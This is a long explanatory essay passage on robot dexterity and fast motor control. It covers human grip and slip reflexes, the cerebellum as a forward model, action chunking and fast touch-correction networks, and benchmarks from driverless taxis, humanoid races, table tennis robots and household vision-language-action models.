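Companies have started to add the missing sensors. Brooks had criticised Figure, a maker of humanoids, for relying on video, and in October 2025 Figure presented a robot with touch sensors in its fingertips. This supports his view that cameras aren't enough, but it doesn't settle whether touch needs a special front end or show that the problem is nearly solved. Lepora quotes a 2008 review's joke that touch sensing "always seems to be a few years away" from widespread use. A robot whose fingertips help it with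 cups it has never held would be better evidence of progress, and the SoTa skin alone did not provide that help.

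## Holding an object without dropping it

Detecting a slip helps only if the hand tightens before the object falls. When a cup starts to slide, people typically squeeze harder about 75 milliseconds later, before they notice the slip. Some robots can detect a slip and calculate a response faster than that. Most trained policies react much later because a large network takes too long to produce each set of movements.

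### The least force that holds a cup

Suppose someone holds a 300-gram cup between thumb and index finger. Gravity pulls it down with 0.3 × 9.8 = 2.9 newtons, the load force. Friction holds it up, and at each finger the friction can't exceed μ × G. Here G is the grip force, with which each finger presses on the cup, and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is lower for slippery surfaces. With two fingers, the cup stays in place only if

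2 × μ × G ≥ 2.9

If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. If condensation lowers μ to 0.35, the minimum rises to 4.2 newtons.

Squeezing as hard as possible would hold a steel cup but tire the hand, and it would crush a paper cup. Zangrandi, D’Alonzo and colleagues (2021) report in *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* that people usually grip with 10% to 40% more force than the minimum needed. For the dry cup, that means 3.2 to 4.1 newtons, so even 4.1 newtons would not hold the cup once it got wet.

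People sense how slippery a surface is almost as soon as they touch it. In *Roles of glabrous skin receptors and sensorimotor memory in automatic control*, Johansson and Westling (1984) had nine people lift a small object with sides of sandpaper, suede or silk. When the material changed between lifts, people's grip began to adapt about 0.1 seconds after contact. Grip force also rose and fell with the load, and the ratio of grip to load stayed roughly constant when people used their other hand to add weights to the object.

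Willemet, Roël and colleagues (2024), in *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, asked 20 people to lift a glass-sided object with only as much force as necessary. It weighed 293 grams, about the same weight as the cup. The eleven who adjusted to the friction before lift-off pressed with 2.6 newtons on average. Eight others pressed with 3.4 newtons, which was enough for both levels of friction in the experiment.

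### From slip to squeeze

When an object starts to slip, the outer edge of the fingertip's contact area slides first while the centre still sticks. The sticking part then shrinks until the whole contact area is sliding. Friction is lower once a surface is moving, so the object speeds up. The early sliding at the edge triggers nerve fibres in the skin, which gives some warning before the whole fingertip slides.

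In the 1984 experiment, people's grip changed 60 to 80 milliseconds after a small slip, and the new balance of forces lasted for the rest of the lift. They rarely noticed the slips. Zhang and Deng cite a later measurement of 74 milliseconds, about half the time a deliberate response takes.

The reaction isn't always so fast. Willemet and colleagues used ultrasonic vibrations to make the glass more slippery while people held it and watched a nature documentary. The median reaction took 274 milliseconds, compared with 192 when the load suddenly rose by half a newton. Part of the difference from 74 milliseconds probably comes from the method, since Willemet and colleagues smoothed the force signal heavily and counted a reaction only when the grip was rising by 0.8 newtons per second. Their object also stayed in place when friction fell, so there was no distinct slip to react to. Only a few people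 noticed the change, and they described it as moisture.

Processing takes up little of the 74 milliseconds. According to Zangrandi and colleagues' review, touch signals take about 20 milliseconds to reach the cortex, and commands take another 11 to get from there to the small hand muscles. The muscles also need time to build up force. *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* puts processing in the brain and spinal cord at about 15 milliseconds. That is only long enough for a few neurons to fire one after another, so a small network could probably do the same processing.

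The stretch reflex is faster still. If somebody bumps the arm holding the cup, the bump stretches some of its muscles. Sensors inside those muscles send spikes to the spinal cord, where the spikes excite the nerve cells that make the same muscles contract. The arm begins to pull back after about 30 milliseconds. A second response, which partly goes through the brain, follows 20 to 30 milliseconds later. People can strengthen it by intending to resist, but they can't switch it off. The stretch reflex is little help against a slip, because a sliding cup barely changes the length of the finger muscles.

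A released object falls ½ × 9.8 × t² metres in t seconds. A slipping cup falls more slowly because friction still carries part of its weight, here assumed to be 80%:

| Delay | Fall after release | Fall while slipping |
|---|---|---|
| 75 ms | 2.8 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 300 ms | 44 cm | 9 cm |

The fingers are still around a slipping cup after 75 milliseconds and can save it, but by 300 milliseconds a cup of ordinary height has probably slid out of the grip.

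### The cerebellum as a predictor

Delays cause trouble even when nothing is falling, because a correction based on an old reading can overshoot. Suppose a grip is 1 newton too weak. Every 50 milliseconds a controller adds the force that was missing, but its readings are one step old:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in grip (N) | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

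At step 2 the grip is right, but the controller is still using the reading from step 1, so it adds another newton. The grip then swings between too weak and too strong forever. Smaller corrections would stop the swinging but take longer to fix the grip. A better controller would predict the effect of the correction it has just sent and add the newton only once.

Engineers call such a predictor a forward model. *Contribution of the Cerebellum to Predictive Motor Control and Its Evaluation* describes the leading view that the brain has one in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons. The cerebellum receives a copy of each command to the muscles and, on this view, predicts the sensory signals that will follow.

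Prediction lets people tighten their grip before they need to. Accelerating the cup upward at 3 metres per second squared increases the load from 2.9 to 3.8 newtons. If people tightened their grip only after a slip, the correction would come 74 milliseconds late. *Preserved cerebellar functions despite structural degeneration in older adults* found that grip force peaks just before the load does during up-and-down arm movements.

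People with cerebellar damage provide evidence that the cerebellum makes these predictions. *Energy exchanges at contact events guide sensorimotor integration* describes a ball-catching study in which they had difficulty preparing the right force before the ball landed, but corrected it normally afterwards. The patients in *Effects of transcranial direct current stimulation on grip force control* gripped much harder than healthy people and matched grip to load less precisely, but most of their peaks in grip still coincided with the peaks in load, so the link between cerebellar damage and poor prediction isn't perfect. The cerebellum may also take part in the slip reflex. In monkeys, its cells respond about 40 milliseconds after an object slips, which is early enough to contribute, but Zangrandi and colleagues found no such evidence in people.

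The circuit that makes the predictions looks much like an artificial network. According to Zhang and Deng, signals cross only three synapses as they pass through it. A middle layer of 50 to 100 billion small cells spreads the input out, and then 15 to 30 million Purkinje cells each add up about 200,000 inputs, almost linearly. This is closer to a weighted sum than anything the pyramidal cells of the cortex do. An error signal changes the synapses that produced a wrong prediction.

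Multiplying the two numbers gives 3 to 6 trillion synapses. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of about 25 to 50 Jetson Thor computers, but predicting the load of a cup must need only a small fraction of them.

### The same grip in a robot

Most trained policies output positions, typically between 5 and 50 times a second. A conventional controller in each joint, the servo loop, turns these positions into force. Up to 1,000 times a second, it measures where the joint is and sets the motor's torque to

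a × (target − position) − b × speed

where a and b are fixed numbers that an engineer has chosen. The first term pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't overshoot.

To hold a cup, such a robot has to aim its fingers at points beneath the cup's surface, as Xu and colleagues' robot did when it pressed on things. If each finger pushes with 1 newton for every millimetre it is short of its target, a target 3.5 millimetres beneath the surface makes it push with 3.5 newtons.

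When the cup gets wet, holding it takes 4.2 newtons. The fingers haven't moved, so they are still 3.5 millimetres short of their target and still push with 3.5 newtons. The servo loop can repeat its calculation 1,000 times a second, but nothing it measures has changed, so it doesn't tighten the grip and the cup slips. The loop needs a new target to make the fingers push harder.

New targets come slowly because one pass through a vision-language-action model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds. Part of that time is spent reading the model's weights from memory. A model with 3 billion 16-bit weights occupies 6 gigabytes, which Jetson Thor takes about 22 milliseconds to read once. Many policies also run part of the network several times for each output.

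The model can't run fast enough to calculate each target separately for joints that need one every 20 milliseconds, so it produces a series of targets at once, called an action chunk. A chunk usually covers half a second to two seconds. The robot carries it out while the model calculates the next one.

During a chunk, new sensor readings don't change the targets. Suppose a policy starts a new chunk every second, using readings that are 200 milliseconds old. If the cup slips just after the robot takes a set of readings, the slip doesn't affect the targets until 1.2 seconds later. The average delay is 0.7 seconds, which is longer than the 0.45 seconds a cup takes to fall one metre.

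Shorter chunks reduce the blind period, but *FutureRTC* (2026) notes that they often cause jerks where one chunk joins the next. Black (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, smooths the joins by fixing the movements the robot will make while the model is calculating, then generating the rest of the new chunk to fit them. A robot using this method lit a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds. But the fixed movements don't respond to anything that happens in the meantime, so the cup would still fall.

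### Adding a reflex

A robot can react sooner if a small, fast network corrects a larger network's plan. *πR²* (2026) does this with readings from the robot's joints, which it updates at every control step while the slower processing of pictures and text is still running.

*RT²C* (Ji, Tang and colleagues, 2026) added touch. Its large model plans a chunk of movements from pictures, and a small network adjusts each movement just before the robot makes it, using the latest readings from the fingertips and joints. While the large model calculates a new chunk, the small network keeps correcting the old one, and the new chunk doesn't include those corrections. The system therefore stores the touch readings from that period and runs the small network through them again on the new chunk before switching to it.

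They tested this on ten two-handed tasks. Average success rose from 71.5% with the large model alone to 76.5% with fast touch added. On three tasks that depend on gentle contact, success rose by 15 percentage points with a blueberry, 20 with a slice of bread and 20 with a thin card. These gains account for more than the whole improvement, so average success on the other seven tasks fell slightly. Fast touch seems to help a lot with delicate objects and little with other kinds of handling.

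*TacPAC* (2026) adds a forecast, somewhat like the cerebellum's. With each chunk, its model also predicts the touch sensor's readings, and a smaller network compares them with the real readings to correct the remaining movements. A correction takes 30.4 milliseconds, which is about 21 times faster than generating a new chunk. Larger world models, which predict what the robot's cameras will show, are far too slow for such corrections. According to Zhang and Deng, those that generate a prediction before acting need 0.3 to 1.2 seconds per chunk, and the largest takes up to 5 seconds.

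A slip reflex can also work without a policy. In *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping*, Ayral, Aloui and Grossard (2026) built one for a four-fingered gripper. Piezoelectric sensors take 10,000 readings a second, and a small recurrent network detects a slip after about 20 milliseconds. Another set of sensors locates where each finger touches the object. The computer then calculates how much harder each finger should press so that the extra forces cancel and don't push the object sideways. Updating the contact points takes less than 5 milliseconds, and choosing the forces takes about 4.

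The robot's total of roughly 30 milliseconds is less than half the human figure of 74 milliseconds, but the two aren't directly comparable. The human figure includes the time until the grip tightens, while the robot's covers only detection and calculation. It leaves out the time needed for signals to travel between sensors, computer and motors, and for the motors to build up force. Other robots detect slips more slowly. The soft fingers in *FORTE* (2025) usually need up to 100 milliseconds.

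### Springs, real and calculated

A hand that yields a little when something pushes it has less to correct. Muscles only pull, so every joint needs at least one muscle for each direction. An active muscle also behaves like a spring and pulls harder when something stretches it. The difference between the two pulls sets the torque that bends the joint, and their sum sets how stiff the joint is. In arbitrary units:

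| Bending muscle | Straightening muscle | Torque (difference) | Stiffness (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 18 |

The torque is the same in both rows, but a given push moves the joint only a third as far in the second. Someone carrying a full cup through a crowd can stiffen their wrist like this without moving it. The stiffer wrist resists a bump immediately, even before the stretch reflex starts, but keeping it stiff takes more effort because the muscles are working against each other.

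Engineers have three ways to give a robot similar springiness, or compliance.

Some robots have a physical spring between each motor and its joint. The spring yields without delay, but its stiffness is fixed when the robot is built.

In impedance control, the computer measures how far something has pushed the arm from its target and commands the force that a spring would produce. If the imaginary spring has a stiffness of 2 newtons per centimetre, a push of 3 centimetres produces 6 newtons. A program can change the stiffness during a movement. The motors must deliver an exact torque, which most industrial arms can't do.

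**Admittance control** is the same calculation in reverse. A sensor at the wrist measures a push of 6 newtons, and the computer moves the target 3 centimetres away. This method works on stiff arms that accept only position commands.

Few trained policies use any of this. Zhang and Deng found only scattered examples of policies that output a stiffness along with a position, so most robot arms are equally stiff whether they are wiping a table or holding an egg.

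### Muscles and motors

In *Evolving humanoid robotic dexterity from toddler to adult*, Khamis (2023) counts 29 muscles in the hand and forearm, which move the joints in 27 ways. These movements aren't fully independent. Most people, for example, can't bend their little finger all the way without moving the ring finger. Khamis calls the body an imprecise machine that does precise work because it has so many sensors. She co-founded a company that sells touch sensors, but her basic point is sound. The same nerve signal produces a different torque depending on the joint's angle and how fast the muscle is shortening, so a person can't control a grip well without feedback.

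A robot hand can be strong enough to hold an object. Ayral and colleagues' gripper presses with up to 20 newtons at each fingertip, about five times what the wet cup needs. Most adults can pinch more than twice as hard as the gripper.

Weight is a bigger problem, and it leads designers to use small motors with gears. A small electric motor spins fast but produces little torque. A 100:1 gearbox multiplies the torque by up to 100 and slows a motor that spins 6,000 times a minute to one turn per second, so a finger takes a quarter of a second to bend by 90 degrees. The gearbox also makes the motor's own resistance to acceleration 10,000 times greater at the finger, because that resistance grows with the square of the gear ratio. As a result, the finger barely yields when something pushes it. Friction in the gears also keeps small contact forces from reaching the motor, so the motor's current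 is a poor measure of how hard the finger is pressing.

Muscles need no gears, and the ones that do most of the gripping sit in the forearm and pull on the fingers through tendons, which keeps the hand light. Ayral and colleagues copied this arrangement with cables. Pushing on one of their gripper's fingers can turn its motor, so the motor's current gives a rough measure of the torque at the joint.

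Other kinds of robot muscle may improve on motors in some respects. Ma's (2025) review of soft robot hands describes air-driven fabric bellows rated for millions of cycles, valves that switch within milliseconds, and actuators that repair themselves. A hand that closed every ten seconds for eight hours a day would reach a million cycles in about a year. But a rating for one part doesn't show how long a complete hand, with its cables, joints and artificial skin, would last.

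People's hands work for decades because muscle and tendon heal, though tendons heal slowly. Robots usually can't heal, but somebody can replace a robot's finger in minutes. These figures come from different machines and different tests, so they don't show which robot hand is closest to a human one. They do suggest that producing force is less difficult than combining it with low weight, a light touch and a long life.

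### Does the body do some of the computing?

Zhang and Deng argue that a policy controlling a compliant body can get information from the world that it would otherwise have to compute. Others make the stronger claim that the body itself computes.

Their best example is the remote-centre-compliance wrist, a robot wrist with no sensors or computer. Pushing a peg into a tight hole normally takes great accuracy, because a stiff arm that is slightly off will jam the peg or break something. This wrist holds the peg with elastic parts, so if the peg touches the sloping rim of the hole, the contact forces shift and turn it until it lines up. A stiff robot would have to measure the error and calculate the same correction.

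Human hands use similar tricks. A soft fingertip molds to the curve of a cup, so the brain doesn't have to work out the finger's exact angle. Someone pushing a rod along a curved slot can press firmly along the slot and let the hand give way sideways. The walls then guide the rod, so the person doesn't have to calculate the curve.

"Computing" slightly overstates what the wrist does, because it corrects one kind of error, and an engineer worked out that correction in advance by choosing the elastic parts. A controller still has to bring the peg to the rim, set how hard to push and detect a jam. In the slot, the person has to choose which direction to keep stiff. Weighted sums can do all of this control.

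The body's contribution to holding an object doesn't count against matrix computation being enough in principle either. If a matrix computation sent the muscles the same signals as the brain does, the muscles and fingertips would yield in the same way and help just as much to hold the object.

A spring simulated in software can respond only as fast as its control loop runs, and a stiff hand keeps moving during the delay. Suppose a hand moving at 20 centimetres per second hits a glass, and the force rises by 5 newtons per millimetre. A loop that runs 1,000 times a second can respond after 0.2 millimetres, when the force is 1 newton. If the response has to wait 100 milliseconds for a policy, the hand travels 2 centimetres and the force reaches 100 newtons, unless the glass breaks first. So a network that does exactly what a brain does could still fail in a stiff robot, because the brain's commands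 rely on a body that yields on contact.

### Arithmetic, speed or hardware?

Existing hardware can easily do the arithmetic needed to catch a slip. A network with 100,000 weights that runs 1,000 times a second needs about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, a five-millionth of what Jetson Thor can do. The large models are too slow to run inside the control loop, but they don't need to, because a small network beside the large one already makes corrections in about 30 milliseconds. The brain also corrects a slip without waiting for a deliberate decision.

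Hardware limits how good those corrections can be. *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) notes that a slip, or a grip that overshoots, develops within tens of milliseconds. A camera behind gel may take only one or two pictures in that time, and the review calls for faster cameras and gels that spring back sooner. Stiff gears also make small, gentle corrections harder.

Even with faster reactions and better hands, a robot would still have to get its first squeeze right, because a fast reflex can't help once the fingers have crushed the object. With touch corrections at every step, the robot that Ji and colleagues built still failed in almost a quarter of its attempts. A person who has never seen a particular paper cup can guess from its look how firmly to hold it, and adjusts within a tenth of a second of touching it. A policy has to learn to make that guess from other cups.

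## Driving, running and table tennis

Some movements are easier for machines than holding a paper cup. In 2026, driverless taxis had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a two-legged robot ran the 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt, and a robot arm beat professional table tennis players, all without artificial skin.

### Driving in cities

A driver turns a wheel and presses two pedals, so the output is little more than a steering angle and an acceleration. Waymo's driverless taxis compute both from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Trained neural networks detect other road users and predict where they will go.

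Friction matters as much in driving as in gripping, but a rough estimate of it is enough for driving. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop if the coefficient of friction is 0.7, and 28 metres if rain halves the coefficient, so a gap of 50 metres is enough in both cases. There may be no equally safe grip force for a wet paper cup, because a grip firm enough to be certain of holding it may also crush it.

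Waymo compared its crashes with those of human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas, up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark was 3.77, so the reduction is 82%. The size of the reduction depends a lot on the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
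| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were of the second type. The data doesn't record fault, so it doesn't show in how many of these another driver ran into a Waymo. A car that brakes whenever its software's output is uncertain could contribute to such crashes without hitting anything.

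The human benchmark comes from police reports on passenger cars in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and its cars still had 95% fewer of them, about 3 instead of 58. Its cars haven't yet driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of deaths alone.

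The percentage reductions also depend on the human benchmark in each place. Waymo's rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are similar (0.67 and 0.86), but the reductions are 90% and 65% because the benchmark is much higher in San Francisco.

"Human drivers" here means everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models, so newer cars don't explain the gap.

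An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The 68% figure isn't directly comparable with figures for injury crashes, since many police-reportable crashes injure nobody.

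Waymo's cars also drive on roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), and none of the five areas gets much snow. When a car encounters something unusual, it can request information from a remote employee, but the car still does the driving. The crash rates therefore reflect the combined performance of networks, maps and people.

The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them to compare its crash rates with people's. Braking from 100 kilometres per hour takes four times as much distance as braking from 50, so good results on city streets don't guarantee equally good results on freeways.

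### Learning to run in a simulator

A running robot can't give itself extra time to react, as a car can by leaving a safe gap, because it will fall if its next step is wrong. Engineers now usually train its policy by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage.

The policy for a humanoid with 29 motors might receive 96 numbers: the angle and speed of each joint, the policy's last 29 commands, the direction of gravity, how fast the body is turning, and the speed and direction in which the robot should move. It outputs 29 target angles, perhaps 50 times a second, and a servo loop in each joint turns these into torque. A network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, a common design, has about 217,000 weights for this task. It needs roughly 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, far less than the image and language models need.

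In the simulator, the robot gains points for moving at the requested speed and loses points for wasting energy or moving jerkily. A fall ends the attempt. If one graphics processor simulates 4,000 robots at ten times normal speed, together they collect about 11 hours of practice every second.

A policy trained in a single simulation would probably fall over in reality, because no simulator matches a real robot exactly. Engineers therefore vary the simulation at random. For example:

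| Property | Range across simulated robots |
|---|---|
| Friction with the ground | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Mass of the torso | 3 kg below to 3 kg above the design value |
| Delay between reading and movement | 0 to 40 milliseconds |

The policy has to do well across all these combinations. It can learn one gait that works for all of them or, if it also receives recent readings, adapt to the robot it is controlling. For example, if a leg moves farther than the command should have moved it, the ground is probably slippery and shorter steps are safer. The real robot behaves like one more variation, as long as its properties lie within the ranges.

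Very wide ranges of random variation produce cautious gaits, because a step that is safe on ice is slow on asphalt. The variation also protects only against the kinds of error that engineers thought to include.

The method also works for whole-body skills other than running. *PACE* (2025) describes a policy that learned table tennis in simulation for a commercial humanoid, the Booster T1. The policy then returned a range of real balls without further training on the robot. Each of the robot's arms had only four joints, compared with seven degrees of freedom in a human arm, which limited the strokes the policy could learn.

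### Races against people

When Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots, in April 2025, operators guided the robots throughout. Only six teams finished, and all of them took over two and a half hours. A year later, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), a robot that navigated by itself won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

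The winner, Lightning, was made by the Chinese phone maker Honor. Another Honor robot, steered by remote control, crossed the line first in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, WYSU (2026) reports. According to Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*, the rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, so that robot's time became almost 58 minutes and it lost. The organisers told Daily Sabah that about 40% of the robots navigated by themselves (*Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race*, 2026).

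Remote control matters less for balance than for navigation. An operator can choose a robot's speed and direction, but human reactions are too slow to place each foot of a machine moving at 7 metres per second. A controller on the robot almost certainly placed the feet in both the remote-controlled and autonomous categories. Both results show that a machine can keep its balance while running, but the autonomous result is better evidence that it can run a race.

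Sprint times fell just as quickly. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close*, 2026), compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Robots also beat the men's records for the 400 metres, 1,500 metres and high jump, although they competed under their own conditions (Live Science, *Faster than Usain Bolt?*). The rules banned remote control in the 400 and 1,500 metres (BBC Science Focus, *Robots just held their own (very chaotic) athletic games*, 2026).

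Speed alone is weak evidence about the computation, since cars have been faster than sprinters for well over a century. Much of a robot's speed comes from its body. An Honor engineer says in PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026) that Lightning has legs about 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system. Staying upright is better evidence of control. If a foot is on the ground for a tenth of a second, about as long as in a human sprint, a policy that runs 50 times a second has about five chances to correct a step.

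A robot that had run the 100 metres in 8.86 seconds a day earlier hit a padded barrier at the finish of the final and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) quotes the roboticist Dennis Hong, who called the run a significant milestone. He said the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

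Robots have also become energy-efficient runners. In November 2024, a four-legged robot called RAIBO2 ran a marathon alongside people in South Korea. It finished in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on one battery charge, as Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*. The course climbed 286 metres and included slippery stretches.

The usual measure of efficiency is the cost of transport, the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance. *四足机器人跑完马拉松* (赵, 2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives 0.25 for RAIBO2 and 0.37 for people. The robot used 1,280 watt-hours over the marathon, or about 109 joules per metre, and had over a third of its battery left. Its designers had combined light legs and better motor circuits with a gait improved by machine learning, so the network accounts for only part of the robot's efficiency.

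Running fits poorly with Erdil's explanation of Moravec's paradox. It is an ancient skill that must have mattered greatly for survival, so machines should have been slow to match it. But robots were outrunning people while robots with touch sensors still often failed at two-handed tasks. This may be because evolution favoured people who could run over rough ground and change direction without falling, and a race on a prepared course tests little of that.

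### Table tennis against professionals

Table tennis adds an opponent who tries to make the next movement difficult. In 2024, Google DeepMind's robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before. It beat every beginner and won 55% of its matches against intermediate players, but lost to all the advanced ones. DeepMind had to adapt the rules because the robot couldn't serve. *HITTER* (2025), which describes a humanoid robot that plays table tennis, calls the arm's performance amateur-level.

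Ace, an arm built by Sony's research company Sony AI, is much stronger. It serves for itself and plays by the official rules. Sony AI (2026) reports the following matches:

| Date | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five elite players | Won three matches, lost two |
| April 2025 | Two professionals | Lost both matches |
| December 2025 | Two elite players | Won both matches |
| December 2025 | Two professionals | Won one match, lost one |
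| March 2026 | Three professionals | Beat each at least once |

"Elite" here means players with over ten years' experience who train an average of 20 hours a week, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*. In the first set of results, Ace won 7 of 13 games against the elite players and 1 of 7 against the professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. By March 2026, Ace could beat Miyuu Kihara, one of the top 25 women in the world rankings, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* (2026). Sony AI's chief scientist, Peter Stone, says that some people are still better than Ace.

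**Sensors.** Nine ordinary cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second. At that rate, a ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 centimetres between pictures. Three other units use event cameras, which report changes in brightness at individual pixels instead of taking whole pictures. The event cameras measure the ball's spin up to 700 times a second, and moving mirrors keep them pointed at the ball. Spin is essential because it changes both the ball's flight and its bounce.

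Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts the robot Ace's delay from perception to movement at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 milliseconds for elite players. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second moves 40 centimetres in Ace's delay and 4.6 metres in the human one, which is more than the 2.74-metre length of the table. Against the fastest shots, people have to start moving before they have seen much of the ball's flight, so they use clues from the opponent's body. Ace offers few such clues, as Boing Boing's *Sony's table tennis robot beat a pro player she couldn't read* (2026) points out.

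Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation, partly by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. The simulated shots started from situations recorded in human play. During training, a second network, called the critic, estimated how well each situation was likely to turn out. Sony AI gave the critic perfect information about the simulation but gave the policy only the kind of readings that real sensors supply. The policy therefore got better feedback in training without depending on information it wouldn't have in a match, where Ace plays without the critic.

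The trained policy worked on the real arm without further adjustment, but only because Sony AI had modelled the arm and the ball very accurately. Matches then revealed errors in the model. It overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so real balls stayed up longer than simulated ones, and some of Ace's hardest returns flew past the table. Better tracking of real balls improved the simulator, which made the robot stronger. This led to faster rallies, which supplied data on faster balls.

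Ace also coped with some situations that are hard to simulate, such as balls that clip the net. It returned over 75% of balls spinning at up to 72 turns per second, but spin in the sport can exceed 160 turns per second, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. Ace also tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when stepping back would give it a better shot. Nobody programmed this habit, and the engineers think it limits the variety of Ace's play.

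Ace's body and sensors make the contest unequal. The arm has eight joints, two of which slide it around, and its controller runs 1,000 times a second. It doesn't have to balance on legs or watch the ball with two eyes in a moving head. The result shows that a trained policy can choose and play winning strokes when it gets extremely good measurements, but not that it could do so with a person's eyes.

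Humanoid robots still have this advantage. At the August 2026 games, twelve teams entered robots that stood on two legs and chose their own shots. According to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026), these robots relied on ten cameras around the table and had none on board.

### Short contacts and clear scores

The contact in these activities is fairly easy to simulate. A table tennis ball stays on the racket for about a millisecond, which is too short for Ace or a person to correct anything, so the simulator mainly has to calculate the ball's motion after the hit from its motion before. A runner's foot stays on the ground for longer, but it is stiffer than a fingertip and usually meets a hard surface. Tyres touch the road all the time, but they seldom slide in ordinary city driving. A hand holding a wet glass is harder to simulate, because its soft fingertips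 deform and partly slide for as long as the grip lasts.

Each activity also has a clear score, such as a runner's time, the points a player wins, or how often a car crashes. But these scores leave some things out. A sprinting robot gains nothing by slowing down gently after the finish line, because the clock has already stopped. A crash rate doesn't include a car that drives into a closed road without hitting anything. Engineers can penalise such behaviour, but only if they anticipate it.

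Cameras, lidar and joint sensors can supply the information the controller needs. People also use touch in these activities, for example to feel the ground under their feet or the ball hitting the racket, but the machines make up for the lack of touch by measuring other things faster and more exactly. This is harder when gripping an object because the fingers hide the contact from cameras.

Matrix computation and existing hardware are therefore enough for some fast, skilled movement, including movement on two legs. This is evidence against a general barrier to neural networks controlling movement. It is weaker evidence for the "whole person" reading, because each result comes from a separate machine built or trained for one activity. A person can drive, run and play table tennis, but Waymo's car can't play table tennis and Ace can't leave its court.

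## Housework in unfamiliar homes

A household robot has to cope with different furniture, bedding and clutter in every home, whereas a racing robot can train for one kind of track. In September 2026, humanoid robots from the company Figure completed 56% of their chores in 30 homes they had never entered. That is a big advance on earlier robots but far below what people expect of each other. Roboticists disagree about whether more training data will close the gap.

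### From pictures and words to movements

Most of the best household robots run on vision-language-action models. One example is *π0.7* (2026), from the US start-up Physical Intelligence. Its largest part, the backbone, is a network that Google had trained on text and pictures. The backbone has four billion weights, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. It turns the camera pictures and the instruction into vectors, which exchange information through attention. The vector for "towel" can then use information from the squares of the picture that show the towel, even if no robot in the training data ever touched one like it.

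The backbone by itself produces text, so π0.7 has a second network, the action expert, to calculate the robot's next movements. The action expert has 860 million weights and uses the backbone's vectors in its calculation.

Training the action expert to output one movement by reducing the squared error fails when people do the same thing in different ways. Suppose a vase stands between the robot's hand and a towel. Half the people in the training data reached 10 centimetres to the left of the vase, and half reached 10 centimetres to the right. The movement with the smallest squared error is the average, which sends the hand into the vase.

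Physical Intelligence's models avoid this with flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement in several small steps. In training, the computer mixes a recorded movement with random numbers, and the network learns to predict the direction from the random numbers to the movement. On the robot, the network starts from new random numbers and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction it predicts. In the vase example, a start of −0.5 would end near −10 and a start of 0.8 near +10, so the hand goes around one side or the other.

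The recorded movements come mainly from teleoperation. A person steers the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, while the computer stores the camera and joint sensor readings and the person's next action. Developers first train the model on recordings of many tasks. They then usually fine-tune it by continuing to train it on recordings of the one task they care about.

Training a model on many tasks before fine-tuning it generally helps. Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, describes a Toyota Research Institute comparison that used 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. On nearly all tasks, a fine-tuned general model did at least as well as models trained on a single task.

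Small errors are known to build up in robots trained by imitation. Skilled operators rarely drop a towel, so their recordings contain few examples of picking one up off the floor. A small error can put the robot in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next movement is likely to be worse.

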